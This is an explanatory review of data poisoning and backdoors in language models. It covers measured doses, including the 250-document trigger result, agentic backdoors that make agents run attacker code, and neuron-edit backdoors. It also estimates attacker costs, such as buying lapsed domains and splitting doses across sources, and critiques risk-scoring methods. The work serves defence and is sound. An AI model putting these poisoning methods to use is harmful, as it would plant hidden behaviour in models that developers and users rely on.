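AI systems that search the web while answering a question seem to retrieve far more text written by strangers than a general crawl does. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that user-generated pages made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the URLs that three research agents retrieved. These figures describe search results rather than training data, and they count a broader class of pages than those with comment sections. But they suggest that a developer who trains on pages its agents have retrieved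 could have a more exposed corpus than one who trains on a general crawl.

Some website owners are already using their access to interfere with training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that people deploy against AI crawlers. Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can forward crawlers' requests to it. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The researchers checked eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's own tarpit and only 14 from Poison Fountain.

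Even if all 564 documents had been in the June crawl, they would have made up less than 0.00003% of its 2.10 billion pages. The count is a minimum, because the researchers could check only addresses they knew about. They searched parts of FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, and found one Nepenthes page. This fits their estimate that FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of such pages. Code may get through filters more easily. In a test of another dataset's filters, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown.

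In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. A major public archive now contains deliberately faulty documents, though in tiny numbers. The domain figures have probably risen for any list that nobody has updated, because its addresses keep expiring. But six of the audited datasets now have published image hashes, so anyone who checks them can reject a swapped picture. The 6.5% for Wikipedia depends on how snapshots and moderation worked in 2021 and 2022, so a developer should measure it again before relying on it.

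The domain audit is also a poor guide to text corpora that store the pages themselves, because buying a domain cannot change a copy that Common Crawl saved last year. The buyer can still decide what the next crawl finds there. The mix of available pages is also changing. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that more than 28% of the best-maintained and most important sources in C4, a widely used web dataset, became fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. If careful publishers leave and open forums stay, the exposed share of the remaining text will rise even if attackers do nothing.

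For the example corpus, the developer could combine these measured rates with the invented domain prices to describe the next round of collection:

| Source | Who could change it | How much | Cost | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl, through comments | Anyone the site allows to comment | Part of the text on 204,000 pages (3.4% of 6 million) | Mostly time | Until the crawler's visit |
| Web crawl, through lapsed domains | Any buyer | 30,000 pages | $10 for ten pages | From purchase until the crawler's visit |
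| Licensed news archive | Journalists and editors | Nothing directly, for a stranger | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Encyclopedia snapshot | Anyone | Any article, but only about one edit in 15 gets through | Mostly time | About an hour before the article is copied |
| Datasets on a public hub | Often unknown | Unknown until the developer checks who can upload | Often nothing | Until the download |

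The developer can't add these rows up. To produce a ranking, the developer has to judge how a brief, free opportunity compares with a lasting one that costs money, and estimate how many poisoned documents an attacker would need.

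## How much poisoned data is enough

Researchers state the poison dose, the amount of poisoned data needed for an effect, either as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. If an attack's success depends on the share, larger corpora are safer, because an attacker has to add more poison as the developer adds clean data. If it depends on the number of documents, a larger corpus gives no such protection and may be less safe, since it usually includes more pages that outsiders can change.

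Until recently, most work on pretraining assumed that attackers control a percentage of the training data. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and others poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. One of their backdoors survived later training even at 0.001%, according to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated part of the work. In Dolma 3 Mix, 0.1% would be more than 6 billion tokens, or several million documents. Zhang's group trained models of every size on the same amount of data, so the number of poisoned documents changed whenever the share did, and the experiments did not separate the effects of the two. The medical and image experiments described earlier did not separate them either.

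### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by researchers mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data, which let them vary the amount of data without changing the model's size. In each of these eight set-ups they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

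The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test the attack, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is very high for gibberish. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

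The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold drop with no visible loss of effect. The attack also worked about equally well when a model of the same size saw four times as much clean data, which suggests that the result isn't only due to larger models learning from fewer examples. Extra clean data probably makes little difference because clean documents never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to do anything else when it appears.

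Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when they were packed densely into the same batches (the groups of examples a model processes before each update). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

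Both behaviours are simple, and the researchers chose them partly because they could measure them during pretraining. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data and whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training. In their own tests of further training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. However, those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not happen to train against it.

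The corpora were also small by commercial standards. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5, at least 38 times the largest amount in the study. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale, although the results don't suggest that the number rises with scale.

### Results from 2026

An experiment by Graf and colleagues is a rough check on the count view, though they designed it for another purpose. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed the training data with short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often each model preferred the favoured name.

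Their 65-million-parameter model, with a poisoned share of 0.01%, and their 709-million-parameter model, with 0.001%, were each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. The preference rose by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger one, so the tenfold difference in share hardly mattered. Other pairs fit this pattern less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the preference by 16.0 points in the 150-million-parameter model, but 520,000 shifted it by only 11.2 in the largest model. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, leaving a shift of about 2 to 3 points in the largest model at every dose.

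A more harmful behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through full, clean post-training. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the harmful command.

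With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model failed this test on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a certain kind of file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The researchers then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the rare string in single training runs. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% with the full number to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. Even a 1.4% rate is worrying in an agent that many people use. The same prompts never produced the command without the trigger.

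How the documents were written and the size of the model also affected the result. At the same 0.1% dose, one way of writing them produced the 92.7% result and another produced 3.2%. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, reached only 13.1% with the more effective documents. Because all of these models trained on a corpus of the same size, the experiment can't show whether the effect depends on the poisoned data's share of the corpus or on the number of poisoned documents. It does show that the figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and shouldn't serve as a general safety threshold.

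*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a result that contradicts the count view. The attack used fine-tuning data to change a model's attitude to Catholicism. It was just as potent with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so success followed the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. The test only doubled the data, and 40% of each dataset was poisoned, which is far from the conditions in pretraining. Still, it makes sense that the share matters more here than for a rare trigger. An attitude has to show up in ordinary conversation, where clean examples can counteract it, while a rare trigger doesn't appear in the clean examples.

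The share also matters when the aim is to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared their perplexity on clean text. With ε for the poisoned share, they define the damage and fit it as follows:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

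C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2. The simplest theory predicts 2, because a little poison moves the model's parameters in proportion to ε, and the loss near the best setting grows with the square of the distance from it. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest this is because poison has an outsized effect on the features a model learns slowly. Whatever the explanation, degrading a model's general performance gets harder as the corpus grows.

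A developer should assume that the number of poisoned examples matters most for rare-trigger backdoors, and that their share of the training data matters most for general degradation. It is less clear which matters more for attempts to change attitudes or beliefs, because the evidence is mixed.

### The example corpus at two sizes

In the example corpus, 250 documents make up 0.0025% of the total, equal to every page on 25 of the 600,000 crawled websites. That is far too few to change any measure of the corpus's diversity. Buying 25 lapsed domain names at the invented price of $10 each would cost the attacker $250.

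Suppose the corpus grows from 10 million to 100 million documents and each source keeps its share. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, that is an increase from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, and both sizes are within the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

| | Original corpus | Ten times larger, if share decides | Ten times larger, if count decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents needed | 250 | 2,500 | 250 |
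| Share of the corpus | 0.0025% | 0.0025% | 0.00025% |
| Websites needed | 25 of 600,000 | 250 of 6 million | 25 of 6 million |
| Cost through lapsed domains | $250 | $2,500 | $250 |
| Pages on lapsed domains | 30,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, the attacker needs one in 120 of the pages on lapsed domains at either corpus size. If it needs a fixed number of pages, that fraction falls from one in 120 to one in 1,200 when the corpus grows tenfold. The developer then has ten times as many vulnerable pages to monitor, while the attacker's costs stay the same.

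### What changes the dose on the way to the model

The number of documents an attacker plants can differ greatly from the number a model is trained on. Deduplication reduces 250 identical pages to one, but it would not have affected the documents in the gibberish experiment, because they all differed. When Graf and colleagues added deduplication to their simulated pipeline, it made no difference to how many planted comments survived. That step compared whole documents, so it would presumably have kept the same comment under two different articles.

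Filters remove far more. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker picking pages at random would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data. At their average inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would need about 190,000 pages, but choosing only pages with comments would reduce that to roughly 6,300.

The filters in this test could not tell poison from ordinary comments very well. They passed 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the pages with their original ones. Such filtering hardly changes the poisoned share, because it removes clean and poisoned pages at similar rates, but it cuts the number of poisoned pages by about 94%. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pages rather than their share, even an undiscriminating filter makes the attack harder, at least until the attacker plants more. The quality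 filter in the earlier example removed half of the web pages but kept all the poisoned ones, so it would raise the share and leave the number unchanged.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting could therefore well prevent the behaviour behind the 250-document figure, but false claims in fluent prose are more likely to remain.

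Mixture weights change how often the model trains on each document. If the 250 documents are in the hub datasets and the developer raises that source from 10% to 30% of a training run of the same length, the model trains on each document three times on average, for 750 exposures. If they are in the web crawl and the developer halves its weight, about 125 remain in the run, which is between the 100 that failed to produce gibberish and the 250 that succeeded.

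Repeated passes over a corpus raise the number of exposures to poisoned documents but not their share of the data. Two passes over the example corpus would give 500 exposures to the 250 documents, and their share would still be 0.0025%. Training on 250 documents twice may not have the same effect as training on 500 different ones. Repetition can work, however, since Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts in each experiment and repeated them to reach the chosen share.

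When poisoned data appears in training also matters. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether poison persists differently through midtraining.

### Smaller datasets after pretraining

Post-training datasets are so small that a few hundred examples can be a noticeable share. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, used roughly 15,000 coding tasks for one stage of training, and 250 examples would be 1.7% of a dataset that size. The people who supply such data have a lot of access to it, though strangers usually have less. If 50 contract workers wrote equal parts of a 15,000-example dataset, each would control 300 examples.

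One worker could be enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three cases the German backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For that model they fitted a formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

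success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attacker would need about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 to reach 80% success, and about 34 among 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that the number needed grows slowly with dataset size. Training settings made a much larger difference than dataset size. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers divided the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by 16.

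*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a higher minimum, and found that the amount of clean data could also matter. The planted behaviour was to answer a user called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned it from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. This minimum applied to batches of 128 examples and appeared to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour persisted even among 400,000 clean examples.

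Diluting the poison with clean data could also strengthen its effect. When the size of the training set stayed fixed, the rate of German answers first rose and then fell as the poisoned share increased. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough separate updates on poisoned data. This may explain part of the pattern, because clean examples spread the poison over more batches. A developer can't rely on adding clean data as a defence, and the number of poisoned examples alone doesn't predict the result.

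Microsoft published several warnings about coding agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, which other developers may download and build on. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the computing units inside the model. The technique needs no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

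Such an edit involves no training data, so no poison dose applies to it. A developer who starts from a downloaded checkpoint has to assess the checkpoint separately, however clean the fine-tuning data is. Microsoft also found that the strongest current agents can detect these edits by looking for abnormal weights. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that nobody can check weights entry by entry as they could a list of records, so removing a backdoor may be harder than finding it. The survey also calls for research on how far a given number of poisoned examples can influence the code a model writes, so developers don't yet have a reliable estimate of the poison dose for code generation.

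### Components that are harmful only together

Two components can each pass inspection and still do harm in combination. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrated this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, using two kinds of file that developers often download with a model. The wrapper is code that prepares prompts and formats answers, and the metadata file holds settings. The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and put corresponding values in the metadata, and the system altered the model's answers only when the two matched. They tested this on fifteen models. Versions that relied on only one file also worked but were easy to detect.

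The attack happens after training and leaves the training data and weights untouched, so it isn't data poisoning in the sense used here. A careful reviewer might also notice the code in the wrapper that changes the answers. But the experiment does show that people who inspect each file separately can miss something they would find by examining how the files work together.

Training data has a simpler version of the same problem, because doses add up across sources. Suppose an attacker places 100 poisoned documents in the web crawl of the example corpus, 100 in the hub datasets and 50 in the encyclopedia. No source contains more than 100, the number that failed in the gibberish experiment, but the model trains on all 250. The attacker would need ten lapsed domains for the crawled pages, at a total cost of $100, and about 750 edits for the encyclopedia articles, at the success rate of one in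 15. A developer who assesses the sources one at a time also needs to estimate how many documents one person could place across all of them.

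## Turning exposure into a score

A risk score is a number or grade that combines judgements or measurements so that an organisation can rank its components. For the example corpus, the score has to combine facts measured in different units, such as the price of lapsed domains and how briefly encyclopedia edits last. Published scoring methods differ in how they combine such information.

### Weights from expert comparisons

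Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, asked eight experts what makes an attack on a machine learning system severe. They used the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare two factors at a time, because people rank pairs more accurately than long lists. It has six steps:

1. The researchers divide severity into categories (what the attacker needs, the attack's impact, its complexity and its performance) and divide some of those again.
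2. Each expert compares pairs of factors within the same group. One question asks which is harder for an attacker to obtain, access to sensor data or to a dataset resembling the real training data, and by how much on a nine-level scale.
3. A calculation turns each expert's answers into weights.
4. The researchers check each expert's answers for contradictions and ask for changes if there are too many.
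5. They measure how far the experts agree with each other.
6. They average the weights across experts and use them to compute a severity score for each attack.

Comparing every pair of 20 factors would take 190 questions. Splitting the factors into two groups of ten reduces this to 91, with 45 questions within each group and one to compare the groups.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose an expert weighs three aspects of exposure: how many documents an outsider could change, how cheaply, and for how long. The expert thinks the number of documents matters twice as much as low cost and four times as much as duration, and that low cost matters three times as much as duration. Each cell below gives the row's importance divided by the column's.

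| | Documents | Cheapness | Time | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Cheapness | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| Time | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Each row's geometric mean is the cube root of the product of its three numbers. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 3.58, gives the weights.

The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent. If documents matter twice as much as cheapness, and cheapness three times as much as time, documents should matter six times as much as time, but the expert said four. The consistency ratio compares the inconsistency in the expert's answers with that in random answers. It is about 0.02 here, well under the usual limit of 0.1. If the expert had said time matters three times as much as cheapness, the ratio would have been above 0.3, and Bitton and colleagues would have asked for new answers.

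The developer can now score components, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose lapsed domains get 4 for documents, 6 for cheapness and 9 for time, and encyclopedia edits get 2, 9 and 1. The weighted averages are 5.2 for the domains and 4.1 for the encyclopedia. But a second expert might give cheapness a weight of 0.56 and documents 0.32. The scores would then be 5.7 and 5.8, and the encyclopedia would rank first. The two experts are equally consistent, so the consistency check can't show which is right.

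In the real study, the eight experts agreed well, scoring 0.75 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. They rated poisoning attacks between 5.6 and 6.8. The highest ratings were 8.0, for copying a model by sending it queries, and 7.9, for a way of finding inputs that fool a model by looking only at its answers. Bitton and colleagues attribute the lower ratings for poisoning to the need for write access to the training data, which the experts considered hard to get. That is reasonable for a bank's customer records, but write access to ten web pages costs $10 in the example corpus, so a developer who copied these ratings for a web crawl would underrate poisoning.

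The second half of the study partly solves this problem, because it takes account of the particular system. An attack graph maps every route an attacker could take, step by step. The researchers calculate the risk of each route as follows:

risk = impact × likelihood

When an attacker has to complete several steps, the method multiplies the likelihoods of those steps. Each weakness has a likelihood of 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71, depending on how hard it is to exploit or how well the attack performs. Any step that doesn't depend on a weakness gets a likelihood of 1.

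Their example is a company that retrains its model every hour from a database on its internal network. Sending the finished model misleading inputs takes one step, with a likelihood of 0.61 and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is 0.20. To poison the model, an attacker has to break into a web server (0.71), then the database (0.61), and then make the poisoning work (0.35), which gives a combined likelihood of 0.15. The impact is twice as high, at 0.66, but the risk is 0.10, so the company should deal with the misleading inputs first.

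If the same company trained on scraped web pages, the poisoner wouldn't need either break-in. The likelihood would be 0.35 and the risk 0.23, so poisoning would rank first. The ranking also depends on the likelihood given to an attack with low performance, which is 0.71 under the paper's formula but 0.35 in its example. The example's figure makes more sense, but with the formula's figure the two original routes would be practically tied at 0.20.

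### A composite score built from incidents

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group gets a likelihood score from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks against the other groups. Training data poisoning, with 31 incidents, scores 4 for likelihood and the maximum of 5 for impact.

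The method divides both grades by 5, so that they run from 0 to 1, and puts their product through a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

L is the likelihood, I is the impact, and k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 3, poisoning gets U = 1 − e^(−2.4) = 0.909. The final score is a weighted sum of U and five modifiers that describe the system and its surroundings:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

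The table shows the calculation for poisoning in a general-purpose public chatbot. The last column gives the uncertainty the researchers assigned to each input.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution | Assigned uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U: likelihood and impact | 0.909 | 0.35 | 0.318 | Both vary by up to 10% |
| C: sensitivity of the use | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.105 | Standard deviation 0.03 |
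| G: level of regulation and oversight | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.113 | Standard deviation 0.02 |
| T: technical exposure | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | Standard deviation 0.05 |
| E: deployment environment | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | Standard deviation 0.03 |
| R: risk left after safeguards | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Standard deviation 0.04 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.756 | |

To test how stable the score is, Muhammad and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of inputs from these ranges and calculated the score for each. The poisoning scores centred on 0.756 with a standard deviation of 0.0116, and 90% were below 0.771. Scores from 0.70 to 0.84 count as "High", so poisoning stays in that tier in practically every draw.

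This narrow spread is not strong evidence that the risk is high, because it follows almost entirely from the ranges in the last column. Multiplying each modifier's standard deviation by its weight and combining the results gives 0.0100. Adding the 10% ranges for likelihood and impact brings the total to about 0.0113, close to the published 0.0116. If the researchers had chosen ranges twice as wide, the spread would have roughly doubled, without any new information about poisoning.

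The real uncertainty is probably much larger. A 10% range around a likelihood of 4 runs from 3.6 to 4.4, so it doesn't cover a grader who would choose 2. With the impact fixed at 5, raising the likelihood from 1 to 5 raises the score from 0.595 to 0.770, a difference 15 times the published standard deviation. There is good reason to doubt the grade of 4, because a backdoor can go unnoticed for years and so never reach an incident database. The incident counts in the paper's table also add up to only 624, about half of the 1,200 the researchers say they sorted.

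The curve makes the most severe combinations stand out less, although Muhammad and colleagues say it does the opposite. Raising the product of the two original grades from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25, the maximum, adds only 0.04. Discriminatory outcomes, the only group with the maximum product, therefore scores 0.014 more than poisoning.

The modifiers contribute 0.438 to the score, more than likelihood and impact do. In this demonstration they are the same for all 29 groups, so they don't affect the ranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this among the common faults of risk assessments, because a factor that is equal for every risk adds work but no information. Because of the modifiers, two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438, which is too high for the "Minimal" tier.

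The main limitation of CORTEX for a data pipeline is that it scores types of failure, not components. All four sources of the example corpus would get the same score for training data poisoning, 0.756, although a stranger can change the hub datasets far more easily than the news archive. Better safeguards would also barely change the score. Reducing R from 0.60 to 0.40, the bottom of its default range, lowers it to 0.726, which is still "High". Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for safeguards is too narrow, that incident databases suffer from underreporting, and that the impact grades rely heavily on expert judgement. To use the formula on a pipeline, the developer would have to give each source its own likelihood, based on measured exposure.

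### Grades based on inspectable files

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to take opinion out of the scoring as far as possible. An assessor looks for specific files, such as scan reports, settings and supplier records, and grades 62 security controls from 0 to 3 according to what the files show. These are the scales for three controls that matter for poisoning:

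| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening training data for poison | None | Ad hoc | Automated checks | Continuous checks that can block data |
| Reviewing suppliers and data sources | None | Questionnaires | Tracked | Reviewed again periodically |
| Auditing text used for fine-tuning or retrieval | None | Partial | Documented | Automated and signed |

The screening control belongs to a group for computer vision systems, so the text audit is the closest match for a language model. Neither scale measures how many documents an outsider could change. A developer could get a 3 for reviewing the public hub's operator every year, even if strangers could still upload anything to the hub.

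The framework then works out how feasible each attack technique is. It takes the techniques and countermeasures from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each countermeasure gets a strength from 0 to 3. If it depends on several mandatory controls, its strength is the lowest of their grades. If some controls can substitute for each other, only the best of those counts. The assessor's organisation also decides in advance which countermeasures are core for each technique and which are optional. The rules for feasibility are:

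- 3, the most feasible, if any core countermeasure has strength 0
- 2 if the weakest core countermeasure has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0
- 1 if the weakest core countermeasure has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1
- 0 if every core countermeasure has strength 3 and every optional one at least 2

The result is the highest level that applies. Suppose the developer of the example corpus treats screening and supplier review as the core countermeasures against poisoning, and has all the optional ones in place. With automated screening (grade 2) but no supplier review (grade 0), feasibility is 3. Sending suppliers a questionnaire reduces it to 2, and tracking them reduces it to 1. To reach 0, the developer needs the top grade for both screening and supplier review.

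Huang and colleagues proved four properties of these rules. Every result stays between 0 and 3, every possible set of grades produces a result, the result always follows the stated order of the rules, and improving a control never makes an attack look more feasible. They turned these properties into 302 claims, and a solver found no counterexample to any of them. The last property is the most useful in practice, because a badly written formula could give an organisation a worse score after it improved its security. The proofs cover only the rules, so they would hold even if the organisation had chosen the wrong core countermeasures.

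The researchers tested the framework on five open-source projects. Public files showed evidence for only 15 of the 62 controls, none of which appear in the table above. The results therefore show how the method behaves but not how well it assesses poisoning. For each project, the researchers multiplied the feasibility of each of 54 techniques by a fixed impact of 2 and added the products, so the worst possible total is 324. They then recalculated the total as if up to eight controls had the top grade.

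| Project | Total before | Total after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

Every total fell, but the highest feasibility in each project was still 3 because core countermeasures outside the improved group were missing. The researchers also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM by adding an automatic bill of materials and a code scanner. In each project, one technique out of 54 moved from feasibility 1 to 0, which lowered KServe's total from 198 to 196.

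Cassava Example, a demonstration program that classifies photographs of leaves, got the worst possible total because it had no evidence for any control, and the framework treats missing evidence as a missing control. The OpenSSF Scorecard is an automated tool that grades public code repositories from 0 to 10 on 18 security practices. It instead leaves a practice out of its average when the evidence is inconclusive, as *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains. If a project scored 8 on one practice and had no evidence for another of equal weight, its average would be 8 under the Scorecard's rule and 4 if missing evidence counted as zero. The stricter rule is safer for data from unknown uploaders, since otherwise a supplier could improve its score by disclosing less.

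Grades still depend partly on the assessor's opinion, even when they are based on inspectable files. A second assessor graded KServe and vLLM from the same files and agreed with the first in 60% of cases. The two grades were at most one level apart in 96.7% of cases, and Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to affect the results much. That may be too optimistic, because in 7 of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, and a single 0 in a core countermeasure is enough to push feasibility to 3.

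### What arithmetic on grades can hide

Grades have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Grade 4 is worse than grade 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper uses the standard classification of measurement scales to explain which calculations are valid. Ordinal scales, which include school marks and most risk grades, support only comparisons such as "higher" and "lower". Adding and averaging require equal distances between grades, and multiplying also requires a true zero, as in amounts of money or numbers of documents.

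Suppose a developer grades two components from 1 to 4 for exposure and for impact, and multiplies the grades. The first component gets 3 for both and scores 9. The second gets 2 for exposure and 4 for impact and scores 8, so the first looks riskier. Now suppose the developer renumbers the four grades 1, 2, 4 and 10, because the top grade describes something much worse than the others. The first component now scores 4 × 4 = 16 and the second 2 × 10 = 20, so the ranking reverses even though the components and the order of the grades are the same.

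Risk tables in real use have the same flaw. Krisper repeats an example from Anthony Cox, a critic of such tables, based on a US military standard. The standard rates a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour as "medium", because each spill is negligible, and a leak of ten pounds once a week as "high". Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

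Averaging can also hide a missing control. If a developer grades five controls 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2.4 out of 3, which looks good even though one control is absent. If the missing control is the screening of training data, the other four may do nothing to stop a poisoned page.

Of the published methods, CORTEX is the most vulnerable to these objections because it multiplies two grades. It gives training data poisoning (4, 5) and prompt injection (5, 4) the same score, and that tie would break if the grades were assigned different numbers. The expert comparisons are less vulnerable because the experts state directly how many times more one factor matters than another. But the attack graphs still convert "low", "medium" and "high" into 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71.

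Huang and colleagues' feasibility rules use only minimums, maximums and comparisons, so relabelling the grades in the same order doesn't affect the results. Their totals add and multiply the grades, which is why they call the totals a heuristic. The ranking of the five projects still doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the grades, as long as those numbers are in the right order, because a project with a worse total has at least as many techniques at or above every level of feasibility. The percentage improvements are less reliable because they do depend on those numbers. KServe's total fell by 7.1%, entirely because seven techniques moved from feasibility 1 to 0. If level 1 counted as 0.1 instead of 1, the fall would be 0.9%.

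If scores are used only to rank components, it doesn't matter whether a 9 is three times as bad as a 3, as long as one component is at least as bad as the other on every factor. That component then comes first whatever the numbers are. But the order of (3, 3) and (2, 4) depends on the numbers, because each component is worse on one factor. Such conflicts are common in data pipelines, since easy access often comes with some other limit. For example, an attacker can edit an encyclopedia for free, but the edits are short-lived. Control of a domain lasts longer, but the attacker has to pay for it. Krisper warns that when one factor tends to fall as another rises, the resulting ranking can be worse than a random one.

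A fixed policy also makes scores repeatable. Huang and colleagues put all their choices, including the grading scales and the list of core countermeasures, into a signed file with a version number. Nobody can rename the grades halfway through, and two people who assign the same grades will always get the same result. This helps auditors, as well as developers who compare the same component in March and in June. But the original choices may still be wrong, and a policy that underrates web data will do so every time it is used.

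Using the lowest grade as the score answers the objection to averages. Grades of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 score 0, so the missing control determines the result. But five zeros also score 0, so a developer who fixes four of them gets no credit. Huang and colleagues saw this when they tried a stricter policy that treated every control as mandatory. All five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements, so the score no longer distinguished them. A sensible compromise is to report the lowest grade with the full list of grades.

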